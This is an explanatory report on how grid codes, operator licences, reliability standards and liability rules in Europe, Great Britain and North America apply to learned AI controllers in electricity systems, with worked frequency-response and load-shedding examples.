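# Liability and grid codes for learned controllers in critical energy infrastructure

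## Learned controllers in power systems and the parties responsible for them

A learned controller is a control system trained to map measurements to actions, either from past data or by trial and error in a simulator. In an electricity system, the measurements include voltage, frequency, prices and weather, and the actions include charging a battery, turning down a wind farm or opening a switch. The industry's technical rules, contracts and liability law developed around equipment that engineers programmed by hand. If a learned controller caused a blackout, it is not obvious whether the cost would fall on the vendor that supplied it, the aggregator that ran it across thousands of homes, or the operator of the network that lost power.

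The traditional alternative to a learned controller is a fixed control law, a formula that an engineer chose. Droop control is the standard example. A generator with a 4% droop would raise its output by its full rating if frequency fell by 4%. Its response to smaller falls is proportional, so a dip from 50 Hz to 49.8 Hz (0.4%) raises output by 10% of its rating. Anyone who has the formula can calculate the response to any dip in advance. A neural network trained for the same job might do it better, since it can also take account of a battery's charge and the price of power, but its response can't be read from a line on a graph, and tests cover only a sample of the conditions it will meet.

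People also use "AI" for optimisers and forecasting tools. An optimiser solves an explicitly stated problem, such as finding the cheapest set of power stations that meets demand without overloading a line. Its answers can be surprising, but its objective and limits can be inspected. A forecasting tool, which is very often learned, predicts a quantity such as tomorrow's solar output, and a person or another program acts on the prediction.

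In practice, it is not always clear whether a system is a learned controller. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), describes neural networks that imitate optimal power flow, the standard calculation for setting generators' output within network limits, but run much faster. Such a network is a learned controller if its output is connected to the generators, however it is marketed. A learned forecast that feeds an ordinary optimiser with nobody checking it first is harder to classify, because the optimiser's rules are readable but a bad forecast still affects the equipment.

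Researchers have also tried reinforcement learning on grid tasks such as battery dispatch and network switching. The program tries an action in a simulated grid, the simulator computes the resulting flows and voltages, and a scoring rule scores the result. The program then adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. After many rounds, this produces a controller that is only as good as the simulator and the scoring rule, and Stewart and colleagues list getting good grid models among the current difficulties. They also describe a hybrid in which the neural network proposes an action and a physics-based check verifies it before it is carried out.

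A frozen model stops changing before it goes into service, so an investigator who has kept the model and its inputs can rerun it after an incident. A model that keeps learning adjusts its parameters in use, so the controller running in November differs slightly from the one that passed a test in March. A vendor can also freeze each version but release a retrained one every few weeks. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), a call for evidence from September, gives the example of a routine model update that subtly shifts how storage runs across a region. It also acknowledges that many regulatory frameworks suit static, deterministic systems better than adaptive models. Freezing a model has a drawback too, because the grid keeps changing after the model is fixed.

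### Four layers of control

Controllers act at four levels of an electricity system, and a different set of firms is responsible for the controllers at each level. The times below are typical orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Response time | Who builds the controller | Who owns and runs it | Who sets and enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverter | Under a millisecond to about a tenth of a second | Inverter manufacturer | Household, business or plant owner; the manufacturer may push updates remotely | Product standards bodies and the grid code; the network operator accepts the connection |
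| Plant | About a tenth of a second to several seconds | Turbine or inverter manufacturer, or a specialist vendor | Plant owner, sometimes through a hired operations firm | The system or network operator checks grid-code compliance; the energy regulator stands behind it |
| Aggregator's fleet | About a second to several minutes | The aggregator or its software vendor | The aggregator runs the software; customers own the devices | Market rules and contracts, with licensing that varies by country |
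| Control room | Minutes, or hours for scheduling | Control-system vendors and the operator's own staff | System operator or network operator | Ofgem in Great Britain; national regulators in the EU; federal and state regulators in the US |

An inverter turns the direct current of a solar panel or battery into the alternating current of the grid. It works too fast for a person to intervene and mostly follows fixed control laws, which already cause trouble without any learning. *Blackouts in 2025*, a survey by the trade magazine POWER, reports that in April 2025 NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, counted more than 15,000 MW of unexpected generation loss across ten major events since 2016. NERC also found that 66% of generator owners had applied protection settings that limited their inverters' ability to ride through a disturbance. So even when an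 inverter has no learned controller, it can be unclear whether the manufacturer's design or the owner's choice of settings was at fault.

The plant controller, one level up, measures voltage and power at the connection point and divides the required output among the plant's inverters or turbines. Grid codes mostly apply to the plant's behaviour at that point, so an engineer can replace the control software with a learned controller without changing the formal requirement.

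Responsibility is spread most widely in the aggregator's fleet. The aggregator's software sends commands over the internet to home batteries, car chargers and heat pumps, an arrangement known as a virtual power plant. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a US Department of Energy projection that such fleets could meet 10 to 20% of peak demand by 2030. The household owns the battery, the manufacturer wrote its firmware, a software vendor may have trained the model, and the aggregator sells the combined response. The local network operator carries the power and may see none of this. The UK government raises the possibility that a large aggregator could come to affect local conditions in ways that a network operator cannot fully observe with conventional tools.

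Engineers still give the instructions in the control room of Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO). They balance supply and demand around the clock to hold frequency at 50 Hz, as Ahmadi explains in *Volta programme*, a presentation on NESO's plans for AI-powered dispatch. The UK government reports that the number of balancing instructions rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. This growing workload is probably the best argument for automating some of the instructions.

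### What is in use, and how much of it acts alone

Operators use AI mostly for forecasting and maintenance. CSIS reports International Energy Agency (IEA) survey figures showing that 70% of operators used AI for asset management and planning, while 23% used it in daily operations. The example given for daily operations is load forecasting, which does not control equipment. The operators surveyed preferred software that advises. Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026) reports that the start-up Open Climate Fix halved NESO's solar forecasting errors by combining weather forecasts, satellite images and live generation readings, which saves £30 million a year in reserve costs. NESO's Grand Optimiser project comes closer to control because it would coordinate the dispatch of power plants and batteries through several digital models at once, but it was still an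 aim in the August 2025 account that Xinhua cites.

Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, gathered around 80 survey responses and held more than 40 interviews. In *Interim AI Adoption Plan*, Yu (2026) found the use of AI in the energy system "partial rather than systemic" and judged that autonomous grid operation was neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world. Yu's full review followed in September, and *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2026) recommends clear governance for increasing autonomy.

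The American picture is similar, but more products are on sale. Stewart and colleagues list commercial tools as of July 2025, including several for dispatching customers' devices, such as Kraken's product and Uplight's AutoGrid Flex. They name one for autonomous real-time grid control, from Google and its Tapestry project. The list rests largely on vendors' own web pages, so it is better evidence of what firms are selling than of what utilities are using. California's system operator has been piloting an assistant that summarises outage reports for staff. *SI-Assisted Fault Detection*, a February 2026 entry in Idaho National Laboratory's technology guide, puts the detection of faults from their signature in the voltage waveform at level 7 of 9 on the technology readiness scale. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is now paying for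 tools to manage grid operations and assist staff in real time.

Stewart and colleagues cite Entergy Louisiana as an example of a system that acts on its own. The utility's AI reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of interruption by rerouting power and isolating faults automatically, which is a counterexample to the view that learned systems never operate switches. But the same account also credits the AI with predicting transformer failures so that crews can replace the equipment in time, and it does not separate the outages avoided by automatic switching from those avoided by replacing equipment.

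There seems to be no published count of learned controllers that act without human involvement. The fleet layer is the most likely place to find them. The UK government lists managing car charging among current uses of AI, and nobody approves each car's charging slot. A single car has little effect on the grid, so this kind of autonomy has been introduced with little of the caution applied in control rooms.

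No public investigation appears to have attributed an outage to a learned controller as of December 2026. The IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026) lists causes such as equipment failure, voltage instability and storms for the major outages of 2025. Some of these outages involved conventional control equipment, and POWER describes two of them. In Chile, a communication failure during routine troubleshooting switched off the protection functions on both circuits of the main north–south line, and 98% of the population lost power. In Cuba, a false signal of overheated steam in a boiler's control system shut down the island's largest generating unit, which brought down the whole power system. The expert panel of ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, attributed the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 to oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generator disconnections.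 The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents has a May 2026 entry titled *AI Data Center Power Surge Threatens US Grid Stability and Consumer Costs* (2026), but it concerns data centres' electricity consumption and involves no malfunction.

That clean record is weak evidence of safety. Few learned controllers have been able to cause a blackout, and if one had contributed to an outage, the utility might not have been able to tell. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thought that few utilities could trace an AI system's inputs and actions afterwards, or the reasons behind them.

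### Frequency and load shedding

The plainest way for a fleet of small devices to cause a large outage is to move together. Conventional generators spin in step with one another, and the frequency of the grid follows their speed. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes at first out of the spinning machines, which slow down. Their stored energy varies with the square of their speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. That is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the initial rate of change:

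rate of change of frequency = f0 × ΔP / (2 × Ek)

Here f0 is the normal frequency, ΔP the sudden imbalance in power and Ek the stored rotational energy. Suppose 400,000 home batteries are each discharging at 3 kW and all switch at once to charging at 3 kW. Each battery's power changes by 6 kW, so the total swing is 2.4 GW. With 120 GW·s of stored energy, a plausible figure for Great Britain when few conventional plants are running, frequency starts to fall at 50 × 2.4 / (2 × 120) = 0.5 Hz per second.

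The British security standard requires the system to withstand a sudden loss of supply of up to 1.8 GW. The battery swing is a third larger than that, and about 300,000 such homes would reach the limit. A fleet can grow to that size one home at a time, while a single power station that large gets years of scrutiny before it connects.

Load shedding is the last defence. Relays at substations measure frequency and disconnect blocks of customers when it falls too far, starting at 48.8 Hz in Great Britain. Falling from 50 Hz at a steady 0.5 Hz per second, frequency would reach that threshold in 2.4 seconds. But fast-acting batteries and other reserves slow the fall within about a second, so the formula gives only the initial rate of fall and is not enough to determine whether anyone loses power. Load shedding can also fail to prevent a blackout. POWER reports that relays cut off 3.6 GW of load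 during the Iberian blackout, but the system still collapsed because excessive voltage was tripping generators across Spain.

A fleet might switch in the same second if every device ran the same model and received the same price signal or the same faulty update. *AI risks for energy networks*, from the British innovation centre Energy Systems Catapult, describes two other risks. Algorithms with conflicting objectives could set up oscillations, and an error in one algorithm could start a reinforcing loop that ends in wide-scale failure. Simultaneous switching is easier to remedy. Spreading the same 2.4 GW over ten minutes produces a ramp of 4 MW per second, which is far easier to balance, but someone must have a duty to spread it.

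Swings of this size already happen without learned controllers. PJM (2026), the regional system operator, reported that nearly 4,000 MW of data-centre load in northern Virginia unexpectedly disconnected and moved to backup generators on 22 July 2026. Losing load pushes frequency up, but PJM's engineers contained the event because PJM belongs to a far larger interconnected system than Britain's, with much more stored energy. On the British figures above, losing 4,000 MW of load would have raised frequency at about 0.8 Hz per second.

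### The kinds of rule involved

A grid code sets out how a plant, network or large load must behave to connect to the system and stay connected. A licence condition binds a company that runs a network, supplies power or controls load, and the regulator can penalise a breach. Certification is a formal finding that a product, or the process that produced it, meets a stated standard, such as one on functional safety. AI law places duties on the firms that supply or use an AI system. Among the uses it permits, the EU AI Act sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Liability law governs who must compensate whom for damage, and whether a party that has paid can recover the money from another.

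## How grid codes test a plant's control system

Under European grid codes, a power station's compliance depends mostly on the voltage, frequency and power at its connection point. The main text is the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/631* (2016), which engineers call the RfG, for "requirements for generators". It binds plant owners across the EU, and its compliance rules remain in UK law after Brexit. It has no separate requirements for learned software. Its draft replacement, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a network code on requirements for grid connection* (2026), takes the same approach.

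### Duties that grow with size

The code sorts plants into four types by capacity, and each type has the duties of the smaller types plus its own. For types B to D, the table gives the highest capacity threshold that a country in continental Europe may set.

| Type | Starts at | Main duties added | How the owner shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 kW | Stay connected through frequency swings; cut output when frequency is too high | A short form, usually with an equipment certificate |
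| B | 1 MW | Ride through faults; agree control settings with the operators | Documents, plus tests or certificates |
| C | 50 MW | Raise output when frequency falls; supply simulation models | A longer list of tests and simulations |
| D | 75 MW | Meet stricter voltage and fault requirements | Three-stage approval before full operation |

Great Britain set lower thresholds for types C and D, at 10 MW and 50 MW, so a 20 MW solar farm that is type C in Britain could be type B in continental Europe.

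Frequency response is the easiest duty to put into numbers. For a plant under droop control, the rule is:

change in power = reference power × (frequency deviation / 50 Hz) / droop

The deadband is a range of small deviations from 50 Hz that the controller is set to ignore. Suppose a 100 MW plant has a 5% droop and frequency moves 0.2 Hz beyond the deadband. That deviation is 0.4% of 50 Hz, and 0.4% divided by 5% is 8%, so the plant changes its output by 8 MW (down if frequency is high, up if it is low). This example uses the plant's full capacity as the reference power. For wind, solar and battery plants, the system operator may instead use the actual output when the response starts, so a wind farm generating 40 MW would change its output by only 3.2 MW.

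A controller complies if it delivers the required 8 MW quickly and steadily enough, whether a formula or a neural network calculates that figure. The draft code gives a wind, solar or battery plant two seconds to cut its output by half its capacity when frequency is too high.

A short circuit on a transmission line pulls voltage down over a wide area until protection equipment isolates the line, which in Europe most commonly takes 150 milliseconds. If plants disconnected during that time, a routine fault would cause a power shortage. The code's fault ride-through requirement therefore sets a curve of voltage against time, and the plant must stay connected as long as the voltage remains above the curve. For a type B wind or solar plant, the transmission operator can require the plant to stay connected through a drop to as little as 5% of normal voltage, for between 140 and 250 milliseconds.

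A few rules concern the control system's internal workings. Owners of type B plants and above must rank their control functions, with protection first, then synthetic inertia (a fast response that imitates the steadying effect of heavy spinning machines), then frequency control, and finally limits on output and ramping. A type C plant must also send its droop and deadband settings to the operator's control centre in real time. A neural network that turns raw measurements directly into power commands has no droop setting to send. The owner could estimate an equivalent figure, but it would be simpler to keep a conventional droop controller and use the learned software only to set its target output. Most owners would probably choose this arrangement because it satisfies the code with the least room for dispute.

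### Models, tests and certificates

The owner of a type C or D plant must give the grid operator a simulation model of it. The operator adds the model to a network simulation and tests faults that nobody would stage on the real grid. Some models represent only the averaged magnitude of voltages and currents, which is enough for slower events. Electromagnetic transient (EMT) models reproduce the waveform, and engineers need them to study interactions between fast inverter controls.

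Engineers next test the physical plant by feeding a false frequency signal into its control system while the real grid stays near 50 Hz, and recording what the plant does. Under the European Commission's 2016 rules, the false signal for the high-frequency test must be large enough to change output by at least 10% of capacity. At 5% droop, that requires a deviation of 0.25 Hz beyond the deadband, so the 0.2 Hz deviation in the example above would be slightly too small. The plant passes if its droop, deadband and speed of response meet the requirements and no undamped oscillation follows. Other tests also sample a few conditions. For instance, a type C plant with conventional generators demonstrates its maximum reactive power, which supports voltage, at three levels of output.

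An owner can often submit an equipment certificate from an accredited certifier instead of running a test. The manufacturer tests a representative unit, and the certificate covers a family of equivalent products. Certificates are the only practical method for type A, because network operators can't send an engineer to every house with solar panels.

Article 40 makes the owner, not the vendor, responsible for keeping the plant compliant throughout its lifetime. The owner must notify the operator before modifying the plant's technical capabilities in a way that may affect compliance, and must report without undue delay any failure that affects compliance. Article 41 lets the operator demand new tests on a regular schedule, or after relevant equipment fails, is modified or is replaced.

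Britain applies these articles through national documents. NESO checks plants on the transmission system under the Grid Code, and local network operators check most others under the G99 connection standard. A large plant first gets permission to energise its internal network, then an interim notification that lets it generate while it completes its tests, and then a final notification. The owner supplies most of the evidence, although Britain tightened the rules on self-certification after the outage of 9 August 2019. British and EU rules treat learned controllers in much the same way, requiring the owner to show that the plant behaves correctly but not requiring anyone to explain how the software makes decisions.

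### North American rules after Order 901

North American rules focus more on what happens after a plant is connected. In Order 901, issued in 2023, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to write new standards for inverter-based plants. FERC relied on twelve NERC reports, which described inverters that cut their output or tripped during disturbances.

Three of the resulting standards, all approved by FERC in 2025, concern how plants behave in service. PRC-028 requires owners to install recorders that capture disturbances. PRC-029 requires plants to ride through specified swings in voltage and frequency. PRC-030 requires owners to investigate unexpected changes in output and correct the causes. If a learned controller passed its commissioning tests but misbehaved two years later, the owner would at least have to investigate under PRC-030.

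A second group of standards covers models. In the order that approved them, FERC (2026) accepted separate definitions of model validation and model verification. Validation compares simulation results with measurements. Verification uses design documents and settings to confirm that a model's structure and parameters represent the real equipment. Validation works as well for a neural network as for anything else, but verification is harder to apply. An engineer can check a droop value against a settings sheet. The same check on 50,000 network weights can confirm that the right file is installed, but it gives the engineer very little information about how the plant will respond.

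The new MOD-033-3 standard requires planners to compare their system models with real grid behaviour at least once every 24 months. A vendor that retrained its controller monthly could release two dozen versions between comparisons. MOD-026-2, which covers models of individual plants, partly addresses this by requiring owners to provide information about changes to a model or its parameters. FERC estimated that 1,834 generator owners would be subject to the modelling rules, including 491 owners of smaller inverter-based plants that NERC was adding to its register.

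The system operators supported MOD-026-2 but objected to exempting owners of older plants from supplying an EMT model when the original manufacturer no longer supports one. They argued that this shifted the burden to planners, who have neither the knowledge nor the access to build such models. NERC replied that owners would have to stress their plants deliberately to work out a model, which could endanger the grid, and that planners could use generic models instead. FERC sided with NERC. The exemption seems reasonable for ordinary inverters, whose designs are similar enough for a generic model to be of some use. If the vendor of a learned controller went out of business, a generic model would be a much poorer substitute.

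IEEE, a professional engineering body, publishes two further standards, which become binding when a regulator or utility adopts them. IEEE 2800 covers inverter-based plants on the transmission system, and IEEE 1547 covers smaller resources on distribution networks. Both specify performance, including ride-through and frequency response, at a defined electrical point without prescribing the type of algorithm.

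### Whether a finite set of tests is enough

An engineer can test a conventional droop controller with only a few frequency steps, which confirm the slope of its response and the points where it starts and stops. The engineer can then safely infer its response at the frequencies in between.

That reasoning fails for a learned policy, which may respond to a frequency of 49.7 Hz one way when the battery is half full and quite differently when it is nearly empty and the price is high. If a controller takes six inputs and engineers want to try ten values of each, they have a million combinations to test. At one minute per test, this would take almost two years and still miss any behaviour that depends on the order of events. Simulation is far faster, but testers still have to choose which cases to run, and the statistical limits of testing apply there too.

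The legal duty covers more than the tests do. A type C plant must remain stable during power oscillations at any operating point within its capability, so an owner could be in breach if the plant passed every test but later became unstable at an untested point. This duty protects the grid in principle, and it puts the risk of untested behaviour on the owner, who may know less about the controller than its vendor does.

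Grid engineers can reasonably reply that system operators have never read the source code of most inverters they connect. Manufacturers treat the code as a trade secret, and the European Commission's draft protects their intellectual property and provides for encrypted simulation models. If a plant rides through faults and delivers the right droop response, the operator has what it needs. A rule about neural networks might also become outdated, or push vendors to relabel the same software. Technology-neutral requirements have wide appeal, and EUGINE, the trade association for engine power plants, argued for them in its *Public Consultation on the revision of the network code* (2026) for reasons unrelated to AI.

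The reply is right to focus on the plant's behaviour, since that is what matters to the grid, but it is less convincing about the evidence for that behaviour. A proprietary inverter is opaque to the operator, but its manufacturer's engineers know what control laws they wrote and can usually explain a strange result. With a neural network, the vendor may be almost as uncertain as the operator. Existing rules did not handle ordinary proprietary controllers especially well either, which is why FERC needed Order 901. The American response was to require better recordings and investigations without requiring disclosure of the controllers' code, and that looks like a sensible model for learned controllers too.

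Both European texts require large plants to record voltage, active power, reactive power and frequency during faults. For an investigator to rerun a decision, the recordings would also need to include the controller's version and its other inputs, such as a price or a forecast.

The largest gap concerns fleets, because the code applies to each connection separately. The 400,000 home batteries in the earlier example count as 400,000 type A plants, each with a valid certificate. Nobody tests the aggregator's software that sends them instructions, because it has no connection point. The draft code requires storage units to be able to change their output "without undue delay" when they receive an instruction, so compliant devices could all carry out the same bad command at once. Adjustable limits on how fast a plant may ramp its output in normal operation begin only at type C, so they don't cover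 these batteries.

### Whether the submitted model reproduces the controller

A learned controller is in one respect easier to model than a conventional one. Engineers often rebuild a plant's controls by hand in a simulation tool, and the copy can come to differ from the real software. If a neural network is frozen, the vendor can compile the same network into the model file, encrypted if necessary, so the control part of the model is an exact copy.

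A learned controller's inputs are harder to simulate. A grid simulator produces voltages, currents and frequency, but not tomorrow's power price or a cloud forecast. The person running the study has to choose values for these, and the combination that causes trouble may not occur to anyone. The European Commission's draft also lets operators require a generic open-source model for studies of cross-border stability. Generic models consist of standard control blocks with adjustable parameters. They could match a learned controller around the few conditions used to tune the model, but there is no reason to expect a match elsewhere.

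If a controller keeps learning in service, the operator's model of it starts to go out of date on the day the owner submits the model. The owner could send regular updates, but each one would have to be validated against measurements, and the controller would have changed again by the time that was finished.

### Whether retraining is a notifiable modification

Article 40 of the European Commission's 2016 regulation applies to planned modifications of "technical capabilities" that may affect compliance. It does not mention software. On a narrow reading, capabilities are what the equipment can do, such as how much power it can produce or how deep a voltage dip it can survive. Updating the controller's weights on the same computer would not change those, so the owner could do it without telling anyone.

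A broader reading fits the code better because the regulation treats stable frequency response and fault ride-through as capabilities, and in a modern inverter plant those depend on software as much as on hardware. The words "may affect" also mean that the duty can apply even when the owner does not expect a breach. A separate rule for plants of type B and above supports this reading. It requires the owner to agree with the operators on any change to the control schemes and settings that matter for transmission stability and emergency action. It would be odd to require agreement for changing one droop setting but not for replacing the entire policy that determines the response.

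Even on the broader reading, whether the owner must notify the operator depends largely on which part of the control system uses the learned software. If a vendor retrains the part of a battery's controller that decides when to buy and sell power, and leaves the conventional droop controller beneath it unchanged, the owner probably doesn't need to notify the operator. If the vendor retrains the network that controls current during voltage dips, the owner clearly should. An update meant to improve trading profits that also slows the plant's recovery after a fault is harder to handle, because the owner would see no reason to notify the operator and only a new round of tests would reveal the change.

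Continuous learning fits the article worst, because there is no separate planned modification for the owner to announce. The most workable interpretation may be to treat switching on the learning function as the modification, with the operator then agreeing limits within which the controller may change. The 2016 text neither rules this out nor provides for it. Vendors can also install updates remotely, and an owner can't give notice of a change the vendor hasn't disclosed, so the duty works only if the supply contract requires the vendor to disclose each new version.

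### The Commission's draft replacement

The articles of the European Commission's draft contain no clause on retraining or software updates. Article 47 repeats the existing duty to notify modifications almost word for word. Other changes in the draft matter for learned controllers, but only indirectly.

Models would have to meet much more detailed requirements. An operator could demand an EMT model that reproduces the plant's detailed response to faults and is valid from 0.2 to 2,500 Hz for the relevant studies. Owners would have to check their models against compliance test results, and national authorities could require an accredited certifier to do this. The complexity of inverters prompted these provisions, but they would also expose some of the differences between a learned controller and a simplified model of it.

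The draft also limits forced oscillations, which are sustained swings in power that can come from a plant's own control system. For a 100 MW solar farm, the default limit on continuous swings would be 500 kW in either direction. Larger swings, up to 2.5 MW, could last at most 180 seconds, with further limits on how often they occur and how quickly they die away. The rule is useful for learned software because it applies while the plant is running and works even if nobody predicted the fault.

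Detailed test procedures would move from the regulation into national compliance schemes, which transmission operators would draft and regulators would approve. A regulator that wanted extra tests after retraining, or a record of software versions, might be able to add these requirements there without waiting for another EU regulation.

The new definition of "significant modernisation" could cause more trouble. National regulators would define the term using criteria in the draft. These include a change in a plant's ability to manage frequency and power and, for types C and D, any change of components other than maintenance. A controller seems to qualify as a component, which is an active element whose response may affect compliance, but the draft doesn't settle whether new weights in an existing controller count as a changed component. A significantly modernised plant must meet the new code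 in full, not only for the part that changed, so the expense would give owners a strong reason to classify retraining as maintenance.

The industry is already wary of having to upgrade existing plants. BDEW, the German utilities' association, asked the Commission in its *Review of the Network Code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026) to limit how far the new code applies to existing plants and to exempt those that connected before the 2016 code. EUGINE also asked for changes to the provisions on modernisation and certification.

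The transitional rules appear to contain a drafting gap. Existing plants would keep the 2016 technical requirements until the end of their lives or until a significant modernisation. But the 2016 compliance articles, including Article 40, would expire two years after the new code enters into force, and their replacements would apply only to plants that connect from that date. Read literally, the rules would leave older plants with technical requirements but no EU-level duty to notify modifications. National codes and connection agreements would probably fill the gap, and the Commission may still correct it.

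According to VDE FNN's *Reinstate established deadlines for the national implementation of the NC RfG 2.0* (2026), a position paper from a German forum on grid technology, the draft largely follows a proposal that ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, made in December 2023. At a meeting of the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee, Alberto Cerretti of the standards body CENELEC complained that the long delay to the draft risked leaving international standards out of line with European rules.

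Consultation on the draft ran from 8 July to 25 August 2026 and drew 117 responses, according to *The EU grid code consultation closed with 117 responses* (2026), an article by the charging vendor Plugchoice. The article draws on the Commission's register, which lists adoption for the last quarter of the year. MLex's *Updated EU electricity grid connection rules for generators open for consultation* (2026) also reported in July that final rules were due in 2026. The Commission does not appear to have announced adoption by early December. Most of the new technical requirements would apply only to plants that connect at least two years after entry into force, so they could not take effect before late 2028. A learned controller installed in a new European wind farm in 2027 will therefore be subject to the 2016 technical requirements, possibly for the life of the plant.

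## What licences and reliability standards require of network and system operators

Grid codes mainly bind plant owners. The companies that run the wires and balance supply with demand have separate duties, which come from licences in Great Britain and from mandatory reliability standards in North America. Most of these duties specify a result and leave the method to the company. If a contractor hired to maintain a line does the work badly, the regulator takes action against the network operator, which has to resolve the problem with the contractor itself. The same applies to software, so an operator that installed a learned controller would keep all its existing duties, and the vendor would have no licence for the regulator to enforce.

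### Licence duties and penalties in Great Britain

The Electricity Act 1989 prohibits companies from transmitting or distributing electricity without a licence or an exemption. It requires distribution companies to maintain an efficient and economical network, and their licences oblige them to follow the industry's technical codes and plan the network to a set standard of security. Under price controls, a company also earns less if its customers lose power more often, or for longer, than its targets allow. These rules apply whether an engineer, a relay or a neural network operates the switches.

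NESO's licence requires it to run the transmission system to the national security standard, which sets the 1.8 GW limit on sudden losses. An outage doesn't prove a breach, since the standard doesn't require the system to survive every combination of failures. NESO can also be in breach when nobody loses power. Suppose a learned scheduler kept enough fast reserve to cover a loss of only 1.4 GW on an evening when the standard required cover for 1.8 GW. Even if no large power station failed, NESO would have run the system below the required level of security.

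NESO must also avoid discriminating between the firms that sell it balancing services. Engineers working under time pressure have often called on a few large power stations instead of many small batteries, even when the batteries were cheaper. A controller trained on records of their instructions could learn the same preference, and NESO would be accountable for it.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, can order a licensee to comply, make it compensate consumers and fine it up to 10% of its turnover. Ofgem doesn't generally have to prove that the company was careless, but some licence conditions require only reasonable steps, and under those it would matter how carefully the company had chosen and tested its software. Fines are probably a weaker threat to NESO, because the government has owned it since October 2024 and it has no private shareholders to bear the loss.

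### Ofgem's guidance on AI

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) sets out good practice for licensees, and for technology companies and AI developers that Ofgem does not license. It was published in May 2026 and updates advice from a year earlier. It creates no new duties, so a company that ignored it would not automatically breach its licence, although Ofgem could presumably refer to it when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable steps.

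Ofgem considers the existing regulatory framework appropriate for AI, based on its current understanding, and notes that licensees must already comply with their licence conditions. It prefers to regulate outcomes because it is very difficult to write detailed rules that cover every eventuality when the technology changes quickly. It has not ruled out changing this view, and it planned to issue a call for input on AI assurance in summer 2026.

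In the same document, Ofgem writes that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. It contrasts them with other software, which may be fully testable. This contrast is a little overstated, since nobody can test every input to a large conventional program either, and a small neural network with fixed weights and few inputs may be easier to analyse than a large control-room system. But Ofgem is right about controllers that take in prices, forecasts and hundreds of measurements.

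Ofgem holds organisations accountable for the consequences of AI use within their organisation and for their users, and expects board members to have ultimate oversight. It also thinks it may be impossible to determine how uncertain an AI component is, so it treats the AI as one part of a larger system and relies on the rest of that system for much of the reliability. It suggests that companies work out how the AI could fail, then add conventional protection, human intervention or an independent monitor to contain the consequences. A battery controller with an unknown error rate is tolerable if a simple limiter prevents it from changing the battery's power by more than 20 MW a minute and the network can absorb a change of that size.

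The guidance also recommends change control and records that explain the basis of AI decisions, in proportion to the risk. A network operator that followed this advice would log each retrained version, though the connection rules might not require an owner to report the same update to anyone.

Ofgem also runs workshops at which companies test real or hypothetical uses of AI against its rules. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) summarises the July session, where participants agreed that AI should support decisions and that people should remain accountable for them. They thought nobody should rely on an AI recommendation for a major investment if it could not be explained or challenged. These were the participants' views, not Ofgem's policy, and they concerned investment decisions, where a board can take weeks to question a recommendation, whereas a control room has minutes at most. Taken literally,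 their condition would also rule out most neural networks, given how Ofgem describes them, but the participants more likely wanted enough explanation for an engineer to challenge the result.

Others are less sure that the existing framework is enough. Energy Systems Catapult recommended work to identify regulatory gaps and decide how much oversight and enforcement different AI applications need. The UK government's *Ofgem Review Final Report*, which is not about AI, concluded that the regulator's structure, tools and capabilities were no longer sufficient for a more complex energy system. Both Ofgem and the government could be right, since a well-drafted licence condition can still be hard to enforce. To establish whether a learned controller caused a breach, Ofgem would need staff who could interpret the controller's records.

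### The Yu review and the government's response

Lucy Yu's independent review, *The Grid We Need Now*, appeared on 8 September 2026. Xinhua reports that it recommends basing grid operation by 2035 and grid planning by 2036 on continuing assessments of how likely and how damaging different disruptions are, rather than on fixed worst cases. The review also proposes a national centre to help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

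Yu's review also calls for clear governance as autonomy increases. In June's interim plan, Yu described autonomy as letting certain grid functions run automatically "within defined parameters and safety frameworks", and warned that autonomy without suitable safety and assurance frameworks introduces new risks. This fairly conservative idea of autonomy is close to Ofgem's advice to put limits around the AI component.

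The move to risk-based operation might change the operator's legal position more than autonomy does. Under a fixed rule, an investigator can check whether NESO held enough reserve to cover the specified loss. A risk-based rule would instead require NESO to keep the estimated risk below an agreed level, so some outages could occur even if it complied fully. If the agreed level were a 0.1% chance of load shedding each day, the chance of at least one event in a year would be 1 − 0.999^365, or about 31%. A single outage would therefore be weak evidence of a breach, and Ofgem would have to examine the model that produced the daily estimates. If that model were learned, Ofgem would face the inspection problem even where engineers still gave every instruction.

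Britain already has some experience of this. NESO regularly compares the cost of covering different losses with their likelihood, and submits the resulting frequency policy to Ofgem for approval. Extending the approach to the whole system would be a much larger step.

The UK government has not yet decided which of Yu's recommendations to adopt. It plans to respond mainly through its first strategy on AI for clean energy, in which it will consider changes to funding, legislation and regulation. In June, Yu expected the strategy before the end of 2026, but by September Martin McCluskey, the minister responsible for AI in energy, was promising it for "next year" in *Minister McCluskey speech on AI for clean energy vision*. McCluskey called the review's proposals exciting but warned against bringing vulnerabilities into the energy system through technology that nobody has fully explored. In its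 call for evidence, which closed on 6 November, the government asked how to introduce autonomy in safe stages and how to maintain accountability when an outcome reflects many small decisions.

### Registered entities and certified operators in North America

US reliability standards have a different legal basis from British licences but a similar effect. FERC explains that either it or NERC can enforce them under the Federal Power Act. The standards bind the owners, operators and users of the bulk power system, which broadly means equipment at 100 kV and above. Penalties can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day.

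NERC registers companies according to the functions they perform. A transmission operator runs the lines in its area, a balancing authority matches supply with demand, and a reliability coordinator monitors a wider region and can give instructions to both. One company may hold several registrations, and each standard lists the functions it applies to. Selling software is not one of the registered functions, so a utility that bought a learned controller would remain responsible for complying with the standards.

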